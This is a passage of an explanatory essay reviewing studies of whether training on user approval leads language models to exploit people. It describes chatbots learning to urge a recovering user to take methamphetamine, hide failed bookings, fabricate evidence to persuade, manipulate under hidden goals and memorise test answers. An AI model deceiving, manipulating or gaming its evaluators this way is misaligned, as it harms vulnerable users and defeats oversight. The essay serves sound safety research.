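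The colour test is the study's best evidence of discovery, because nothing about liking red suggests that a person wants bad advice. The chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" slowed training by making the chatbot more careful with users described that way.

Targeting also hides the behaviour from tests. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. One reader of the post suggested adding the susceptible users' traits to the test prompts, which the researchers expected to expose some but not all of the behaviour.

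*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that even a small proportion of biased users made a model markedly less honest in general.

### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data, including examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

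They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They gave it a short general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in some runs they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk, it flagged most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost all of them. The chatbot still learned to be harmful, because the mildly bad replies that passed the filter earned higher ratings than the good ones. Its replies then became more harmful than any it had trained on. A policy can therefore learn extreme behaviour from data containing only mild cases, which is one possible explanation for GPT-4o's flattery.

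In the booking setting, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it more often steered users away from booking. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot warned that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This is harder for users to detect than a fictitious flight, which they would discover at the airport, because they may never learn that the booking failed if they decide not to go.

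Carroll compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, and Ofria's first repair had a similar result. But the unfiltered chatbot had already used the subtler approach sometimes, so the approach wasn't new when the filter removed the more successful alternative. The simulated error message also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made the chatbot more likely to talk users out of their plans.

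### What the chatbot wrote in its scratchpad

To see how the trained chatbot would justify its advice, the researchers took a version trained with 10% susceptible users and gave it a scratchpad to write in before each reply. In one test case, Pedro, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, was thinking of taking a little to stay awake at work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot wrote in the scratchpad that he needed the drug to keep his job, then told him to take it. When his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot warned against a relapse in both the scratchpad and the reply.

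The scratchpads almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers tried to rule out this excuse with a profile in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user. In one scratchpad, the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong, and only one reply in 20 advised against the drug. Open statements about exploiting the user's weaknesses were rare. The researchers call the usual pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct elaborate reasons for something they already want to do.

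Training never used the scratchpad, so the ratings could not have directly shaped what the chatbot wrote there. That fits with the chatbot having learned what to say to which users and produced the reasons afterwards. It could have followed a rule as simple as "encourage users described as dependent in their profiles".

The scratchpads also contain plans for influencing people, such as leaving out the drug's dangers, and these would count as deliberate manipulation if they guided the replies. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also pressed the chatbot to keep explaining its motives until it reached their root, because milder instructions had produced only vague reasons. Some of the motives it gave may therefore be invented. This makes the scratchpads weak evidence for or against planned deception.

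### Who supplied the weaknesses

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers built the weaknesses into it themselves. For example, they instructed the model that rated therapy conversations about overspending that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the advice setting, simulated users who took the risk then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The booking chatbot's instructions stated that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

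Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. They argue that some real users are bound to give feedback of this kind, because people like to hear that they are right, rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and often can't see what a chatbot has done. If even 2% of users are enough to produce the behaviour, the simulated users don't have to resemble people in general. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical, so they cite Wen and colleagues' study of human evaluators as support.

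They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm come from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but a few cases can't show that the training was responsible.

The argument about small minorities answers how many susceptible users training needs, but not whether real people's ratings would keep rising as the advice got worse. In the study of replies to personal conflicts described earlier, participants rated the two most flattering levels of reply lower than the milder ones. Real feedback might therefore teach a chatbot to go along with a gambler's excuses but not to help with theft. A few people may well reward the extreme advice too, but nobody has measured how many.

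The booking result is more convincing on this point. Carroll distinguishes weaknesses that only some users have from those that everyone shares, such as not seeing the chatbot's calls to its tools. Almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through, and would give a thumbs-up long before the trip. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on a gullible minority, although the chatbot didn't have to discover the weakness because its instructions described it.

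The researchers accept that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Raters who talk to the model themselves are an exception, because the conversation contains some information about them.

### Training to win customers, voters and jurors

Later experiments come closer to a test of discovery, because nobody told the simulated audiences to reward falsehood. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the versions the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the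 audience thought of each version.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but false or misleading claims became more common in most cases. The table shows the results for the second method. An untrained model would win 50% of comparisons against itself.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
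| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's false posts nearly tripled, from about 17 before training to 49 after, but choosing the better of two versions can at most double the share of posts with any particular feature. Some of that rise must have come from other effects of the fine-tuning or from chance, which matters more when the counts are this small.

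The persuasion carried over to people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. The extra false claims can't explain this six-point gain. Even if each of the three additional misleading pitches per thousand had turned a loss into a win, the win rate would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

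Falsehood was probably a side effect of training the model to write attractive pitches. Concrete details tend to make a pitch more attractive, and a model that adds more of them will sometimes make one up. One trained pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't penalize made-up details.

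The increase in falsehood also depended on how the audience was described. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, win rates in sales and elections rose at least as much on average. Misleading sales pitches still became more common on average, but false claims in campaign statements did not.

Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). A small Qwen model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger one played a juror who saw only what the prosecutor presented. The prosecutor was rewarded mainly for increasing the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, though it was told to be honest and that the juror was rational. When the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, 100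 steps of training raised its average final belief from 59% to 96%. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

This juror had no way to check the claims, though nobody had designed it to favour invented evidence. Honest appeals to logic were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward didn't distinguish honest appeals from fabrication, so training could favour whatever was easiest to find.

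Many of the invented claims may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims from the trials were true, and the models became worse at recognizing the same claims as invented as training went on. Yet teaching a model to spot invented claims almost perfectly barely reduced its use of misleading or coercive tactics. Directly penalizing those tactics cut their use by more than half, but the reduction was mostly in coercive tactics, and persuasiveness improved much less than without the penalty.

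Training for a commercial goal can have similar results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining models trained only to maximize their own gains became deceptive, even though training explicitly pulled them towards the original model. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the training run was short.

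### Whether simulated users stand in for people

These later results still depend on simulated audiences, which can differ from people in ways that matter to training. In *PRISM-X* (2026), real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In conversations with real users, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next turn. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. A simulation could therefore understate some dangers of training on real conversations and exaggerate others.

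A policy can also learn tricks that work only on simulated users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that training can exploit these users' quirks, such as agreeing with a model's errors. El and Zou's test on people suggests that the appeal of their sales pitches isn't limited to simulated users, but they didn't test whether people would reward drug advice from a therapist or believe invented evidence in a trial.

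### Discovery or exploitation

Williams and colleagues mainly showed how training exploits weaknesses that researchers have built in. They decided that some simulated users would reward harmful advice, and they gave those users recognizable traits. During training, the model learned which traits went with which ratings, even when the trait was a favourite colour, and it learned to give replies that the original model almost never gave. This is an impressive result for a search without intent, and it suggests that the critics' picture of one crude trick applied to everybody is too simple. It doesn't show that training can find a human weakness that no one knew about.

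The trials are closer to independent discovery, since the reward depended only on the juror's belief. Even there, training led to inventing facts for people who can't check them, a tactic a human swindler would already know.

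## Selection and instructed persuasion compared on human participants

Invented evidence persuaded a simulated juror, but only experiments on people can show whether selection makes models as persuasive as instructions do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects by having 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues.

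Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured a chatbot's effect in points on that scale by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

### Choosing the most persuasive draft

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers did not specify which techniques the reward model should favour.

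This is best-of-n, repeated for each of about seven replies in a typical conversation. One choice could make a reply at most 12 times as likely, but seven choices could make a particular sequence of replies up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely, so in principle the procedure could produce conversations that the chatbot would otherwise almost never have had.

On two open Llama models, selection added 2.32 points to the average effect. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained as chatbots gained much less. They gained nothing measurable in an experiment with 12 drafts and 0.80 points in another with 20. Their weighted average gain was 0.63 points.

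Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the companies' models write similar drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If they are right, this supports the critics' point that selection is limited by what a model already tends to write.

Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One likely reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, so the models copied a lot that hadn't helped. The reward model had a better chance of telling persuasive messages from easily persuaded participants, because it compared drafts meant for the same person at the same point in the conversation.

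### Telling the model how to persuade

Every chatbot also received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt just told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Others told it to use stories, signs that similar people agreed, or techniques that the researchers had collected from parliamentary debates.

| Change | Compared with | Gain in points |
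|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open models | Same models without selection | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks replies, companies' models | Same models without selection | 0.63 |
| Information prompt | Basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Next-best prompt | Basic prompt | 1.37 |
| Ten times the training compute | Trend across all models | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | No such information | 0.43 |

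Two techniques that psychologists regard well did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Expert opinion was therefore an unreliable guide to what persuades people, which is one reason to expect that selection could sometimes beat instructions.

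The table's figures for selection (2.32 points) and a good instruction (2.29 points) are not directly comparable, because the first comes from two Llama models and averages over all the prompts, while the second comes from the whole range of models. For the companies' models, the information prompt probably helped more than selection did. The reward model chose only among drafts that followed the same prompt, so selection was always used together with a prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues think selection would have done better if the reward model could also have chosen between prompts.

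The information prompt's advantage did not carry over to newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of participants on its side by about 20 percentage points when given only a plain request to persuade, but by 11 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect increased from 17 points to 20 with the information prompt.

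With the plain request, GPT-5 often urged people to do something concrete, such as calling their state representative. People changed their opinions more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those that cited more sources and numbers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the information prompt steered GPT-5 away from a method that worked better. Following bad instructions can make a chatbot less persuasive, so a comparison that uses a single prompt may underestimate what deliberate persuasion can do.

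### What selection favoured

On the Llama models, selection added 1.15 checkable factual claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues regard the number of such claims as the main source of persuasive power, and estimate that it explains 44% of the variation in effect between all their conditions. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points.

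At that rate, however, 1.15 extra claims would add only about 0.35 points, or 15% of what selection gained. That leaves most of the gain unexplained, though the rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to selection. The reward model may have picked drafts that were clearer or that answered the participant's objections better. It may also have picked drafts that used tricks nobody has identified.

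The researchers had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The information prompt lowered accuracy more in the most persuasive models. GPT-4o's March 2025 version made accurate claims 62% of the time with that prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

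The prompt had asked for high-quality facts, so these errors probably arose because GPT-4o needed so many facts that it ran short of true ones. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance, so there was no sign that lying on purpose helped. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is a weak test of deliberate deception.

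A change in OpenAI's training had a larger effect than either selection or the information prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. If the cause was training on users' approval, then selection not aimed at persuasion had a larger effect on persuasiveness than selection for persuasion. New data or a different style of answering could also explain the differences.

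### Scale and personal information

Among the open models, which the researchers had all given the same chat training, larger models were more persuasive, by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, picking the best of 12 drafts was about as effective as a 19-fold increase in compute. Among the companies' models, the trend was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in training seem to have mattered more than size for those models.

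In some conversations the reward model was given the participant's age, education, party and reasons for holding their opinion, but no form of personalization increased persuasion by more than one point. Selection therefore seems to have found methods that work on people in general. But the reward model always had access to the conversation so far, and people reveal a good deal about themselves when they argue about politics.

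### Changing opinions and winning approval

These results are only indirect evidence about RLHF. All the chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the experiments show only what selection adds when the intention to persuade is already there. The reward model also predicted changes of opinion rather than approval. A chatbot that agreed with everything a participant said would not change the participant's opinion and would score nothing, so selection could not favor sycophancy, the best-documented exploit of approval training.

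An effect on opinion also isn't necessarily an exploit, because a participant who changes her mind after learning something true and relevant has used her judgment well. The effects of 2.32 and 2.29 points include both this kind of persuasion and whatever got past people's judgment, and the data can't fully separate the two.

Changing someone's opinion is harder than getting a thumbs-up from them. In the first experiment, which did not use the reward model, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so people had evidently not just clicked on a different number to please the researchers.

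### A covert goal, with and without manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what difference it makes to instruct a chatbot to manipulate people when it already has a hidden goal. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, some divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented health supplements.

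One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as making the participant favour the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attacks on other groups. The second version had the same hidden goal but no instructions to use these tactics, and it was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the chatbot.

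The researchers used a language model to detect the tactics, but only in the policy conversations, where they had checked its accuracy. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the one given only the goal. In additional conversations with simulated participants, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. When the chatbot's task was just to help the participant decide, the rate was 1.9%. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, even when the chatbot was also told to be honest.

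The difference in effect was much smaller. The table gives the share of initially opposed participants who changed sides, and the share of initially neutral or agreeing participants whose view grew considerably stronger. The percentages are calculated from counts published by Akbulut and colleagues.

| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
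| Policy, view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, view strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, view strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant in both health comparisons and in how much they strengthened financial views, but not in the other three comparisons. The chatbots had a similar influence on what participants did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

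The instructions to manipulate may still have helped. The chatbot that had them did better on all twelve outcomes, including participants' actions, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. Its lead in getting participants to change sides on policy was nearly 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 either way, so a large advantage on that subject is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

The exception was health, where the chatbot with only the goal did no better than the cards. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for the manipulative chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its prompt, which made it dull to talk to. The instructions to manipulate may have helped partly by making the chatbot livelier. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because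 the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, they were more willing to commit money but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons pooled people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had read the cards, so they show that the three populations responded differently to the study as a whole, but not whether manipulation works better in one country than in another.

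### Why more manipulation did not reliably bring more success

Appeals to fear or guilt seem to have backfired, since participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations that included them. Participants were more likely to move towards it when the chatbot attacked other groups or cast doubt on outside sources of information. Fear, guilt and attacks on other groups were the three most common tactics, so a high count of tactics included many that may have made the chatbot less persuasive. But the chatbot may have turned to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

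Ordinary argument probably accounts for most of the persuasion. The chatbot with only a hidden goal used none of the listed tactics in 91% of its policy replies, yet it changed many more minds than the cards did. Unlike the cards, it could answer objections and keep producing reasons. The effect of a few extra appeals to fear would be hard to detect on top of that.

Counting tactics is also a crude measure, because a clumsy threat counts as much as a well-judged one. The language model that did the counting was reliable on clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of mostly difficult cases. Such errors make any real connection between tactics and success look weaker than it is.

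Selection has an advantage over a prompt that fixes the tactics in advance. If guilt puts people off, a chatbot prompted to use it goes on doing so, while training on results would make guilt rarer and keep whatever worked. But Akbulut and colleagues did not train either chatbot on participants' responses, so their experiment compares two degrees of deliberate influence and doesn't test this advantage.

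### An attacker trained on a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, deliberately built an attacker that learns from results. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices. Finally, they had the adversary play against people.

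In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face if their choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. People should have had no reason to prefer either square, but they picked the one the adversary was steering them toward 70% of the time.

The adversary achieved this mainly by hiding the rewards on the other square. It first rewarded the target often enough to establish a preference. Once a person was likely to choose the target again, it put a reward on the other square, where the person would not see it. With people who tended to alternate, it put the reward there when they had just tried that square without success and were about to switch back.

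The second game required people to press a key for common symbols and not press it for rare ones. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and had no information about the individual player. It still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by spreading the rare symbols through the game, with more of them towards the end.

In the third game, which involved trust, a person could give the adversary up to 20 units of money in each of ten rounds. The amount given was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. An adversary trained to make both sides' earnings equal was also generous early on to encourage investment, but then shared the proceeds.

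Dezfouli and colleagues chose the adversary's goals, but reinforcement learning found the tactic of building trust and then betraying it, much as it found the robot hand's false grasp. The result is evidence for both sides, because the researchers intended the attack but did not specify its tactics. It shows that an undirected search can discover well-timed manipulation of people, at least when its reward depends only on manipulating them.

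RLHF has a similar structure, with a reward model in place of the network that imitated people's choices, but two differences favour the critics. The adversary had only four options per turn in the first game and five in the third, so it could try them all many times, while a chatbot has more possible answers than any training run could sample. The adversary also could not gain anything from honest work, as in Bukharin and colleagues' attack on reward models, whereas a chatbot often wins approval by giving a good answer.

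The adversary's methods were closely fitted to the kind of learner it had trained against. An adversary trained on human data got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained on that algorithm. Even against people, the adversary trained on human data did a little worse than the 76% it reached against the network that imitated them. A policy trained against a reward model should similarly lose some of its advantage when real raters judge its outputs.

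### Machine search against human insight

The game with two squares comes from a contest described in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Academic teams were invited to design reward schedules that would make people prefer one of two equally good options. Teams could rely on psychological intuition or on a mathematical model of how people choose. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the outcome for more than 3,000 participants, each of whom was given one of the schedules.

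Accounts conflict over which schedule won. Technion UK (2025) says it was one based on a computational model called CATIE. *Behind RaCaS*, an article by an entrant, says it was one developed from a hunch that people like regularity, and reports 69.8% success. If that figure is right, a schedule that began as a person's hunch did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, though the players and conditions may have differed.

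All the entrants intended to influence people, so the contest compares search and insight as ways of planning an attack. Its method is still the closest match to the comparison that the intent-free attack argument needs, because all the entrants worked on the same task with the same measure of success. Neither search nor insight clearly did better on a task this small.

### What a clean comparison would need

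No published experiment has tested a policy shaped only by approval and a chatbot told to manipulate on the same people and the same task. Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension policy and Khan and colleagues' instructed debaters came close, since both argued about questions from the same dataset. But the models were different, and only Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the stories the questions were about.

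A clean experiment would start from a single model and a task with known answers that the raters can't see. The researchers would prepare four versions:

- **The starting model**, with a neutral instruction to answer the question.
- **The selected policy**, which has the same neutral instruction and has gone through training on raters' approval.
- **The instructed manipulator**, which has had no such training but has instructions to get its answers accepted by any means.
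- **An honest control**, trained on correct answers, to show how much approval better work would earn.

Raters drawn from one pool would judge all four in random order, without knowing which was which. None of these raters should have supplied the training verdicts, so that any fit the researchers found would be to raters in general.

The manipulator would need a fair chance to learn about the raters. Training gives the selected policy thousands of their verdicts to learn from, while a prompt may contain nothing about them. The researchers could run the manipulator once without past verdicts and once with a sample of them. They would also need to try several prompts, given how much a single instruction changed GPT-5's results.

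Wrong answers pose a harder problem because the selected policy might earn more approval by being right more often, which isn't an exploit. Researchers could compare false positive rates on questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and check that the mistakes were about equally serious. Giving both versions the same wrong answer to defend would be simpler but would amount to telling the selected policy to deceive.

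Each of the three measures of depth would need its own test. The first test would measure the change in approval and in the false positive rate. In the second, raters would review the same answers again with more time and their usual tools. In the third, the researchers would bring in raters with different habits, tell both versions about the new raters, and see which version adjusts.

Such an experiment would be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 50% and 55%, researchers would need nearly 1,600 wrong answers from each version, with a separate rater for each answer. At three minutes per answer, that is about 80 hours of rating per version if all the answers are wrong, or 160 if half are right. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than 91,000 conversations averaging nine minutes, or over 13,000 hours in total.

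## Whether more capable models find subtler exploits

Even a clean comparison between a policy shaped by selection and a model instructed to manipulate would cover only one generation of models. A more capable model might exploit its raters less often, in ways that are harder to notice, or with worse results when it succeeds.

### Frequency, subtlety and distortion

Suppose an accountant reviews 100 financial reports from each of two models. Thirty of the weaker model's reports overstate profit. She catches 24 of these and approves the other six, each wrong by £1,000. The stronger model overstates profit in five reports, but she approves four of them, each wrong by £10,000.

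With the stronger model, the exploit was a sixth as frequent but subtler, since 80% of cases got past her, up from 20%. The average error she accepted per report (the distortion) rose from £60 to £400. A company that relied on her approval would be worse off with the stronger model, even though that model would look better to anyone who counted only the faulty reports.

Most research on capability measures how often models exploit their evaluators, and it can count only the exploits that somebody detects. A falling count can therefore mean that a model exploits its evaluator less often, or that its exploits have become harder to detect.

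### Why capability pulls in both directions

A more capable model is more likely to write a subtle exploit in the first place. In the earlier example of the nurse, each part of a three-part trick appeared in one answer in a thousand. If a better model writes each part in one answer in a hundred, all three appear together in one answer in a million instead of one in a billion. A million answers then have about a 63% chance of containing the whole trick, even if the nurse rewards none of the parts separately.

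Better models also do work that is harder to check. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, compare an AI agent to an employee whose boss can measure only part of the job, and who therefore puts more effort into that part. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and one with twenty has 190. Wang and Huang prove, under their assumptions, that a checking budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of these interactions. They conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to assess than by doing it better.

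However, more capable models also earn more reward from honest work. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems honestly, while a trick gets past the rater half the time, so training favours the trick. If a better model solves 90% honestly and its trick works 80% of the time, training favours honest work even though the trick has improved. On harder problems, of which the better model can solve only 10%, training favours the trick again.

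Exploits should become rarer on a fixed set of tasks as models improve, but they should persist on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where raters are also least able to check the answers.

### What researchers found in 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

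In one simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. It was supposed to shorten journeys, but its reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge, which let the other cars drive faster. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

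The exploit was easy to see, since anyone watching the road would notice a parked car. But its sudden appearance was worrying, because tests of smaller agents would have given little warning. Greater capability did not always make things worse. In Riverraid, for example, larger networks flew more skilfully, and their real scores rose along with the flawed reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found almost no effect of policy size in language models. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. The researchers then trained policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true quality rose and then fell, according to

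R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). A larger reward model lowered β, which moved the peak farther from the starting policy. If α/β rose from 3 to 3.5, for example, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 148 instead of 55. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the reward models overestimated the quality of both by similar amounts.

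The comparison included only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the pattern might not hold for stronger models.

It did not hold in a more recent experiment. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories that an AI judge preferred, and measured quality with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. When the judge used in training reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality but began to decline after about 130 steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy did not begin to decline until about step 320, and smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. The largest policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though the researchers could not confirm this. With judges that gave only a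 verdict, larger policies ended with higher quality and did not decline early.

### Sycophancy and model size

An early finding that larger models are more sycophantic does not by itself show that capability makes exploits more common. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes the same pattern in Google's PaLM models, where sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% between 62 billion and 540 billion. PaLM had not been trained on human approval, so raters could not have caused this trend.

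Later results conflict. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), larger Qwen models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, while larger Llama 2 models were no less sycophantic. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models gave way later and changed their position less often. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) also found that sycophancy fell with size among small models that assess images, with size explaining about 93% of the variation.

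Part of the conflict may arise because studies use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before, during and after their later training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. Only the second behaviour looks like a product of that training, and the 2022 tests mostly measured something closer to the first.

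### Coding agents and the tests they can see

More recent evidence comes mainly from programming, where researchers can compare a program's score with how well it works. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

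All the agents got near-perfect scores on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. The gap was also larger on bigger tasks, reaching at most 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks had larger gaps than some long ones.

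Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers to the tests. But an agent also leaves this kind of gap when it tries to make the features work together and fails. The benchmark is therefore a better measure of how far the visible tests overrate a program than of how often agents cheat. Stronger models may get their result largely because they are better programmers.

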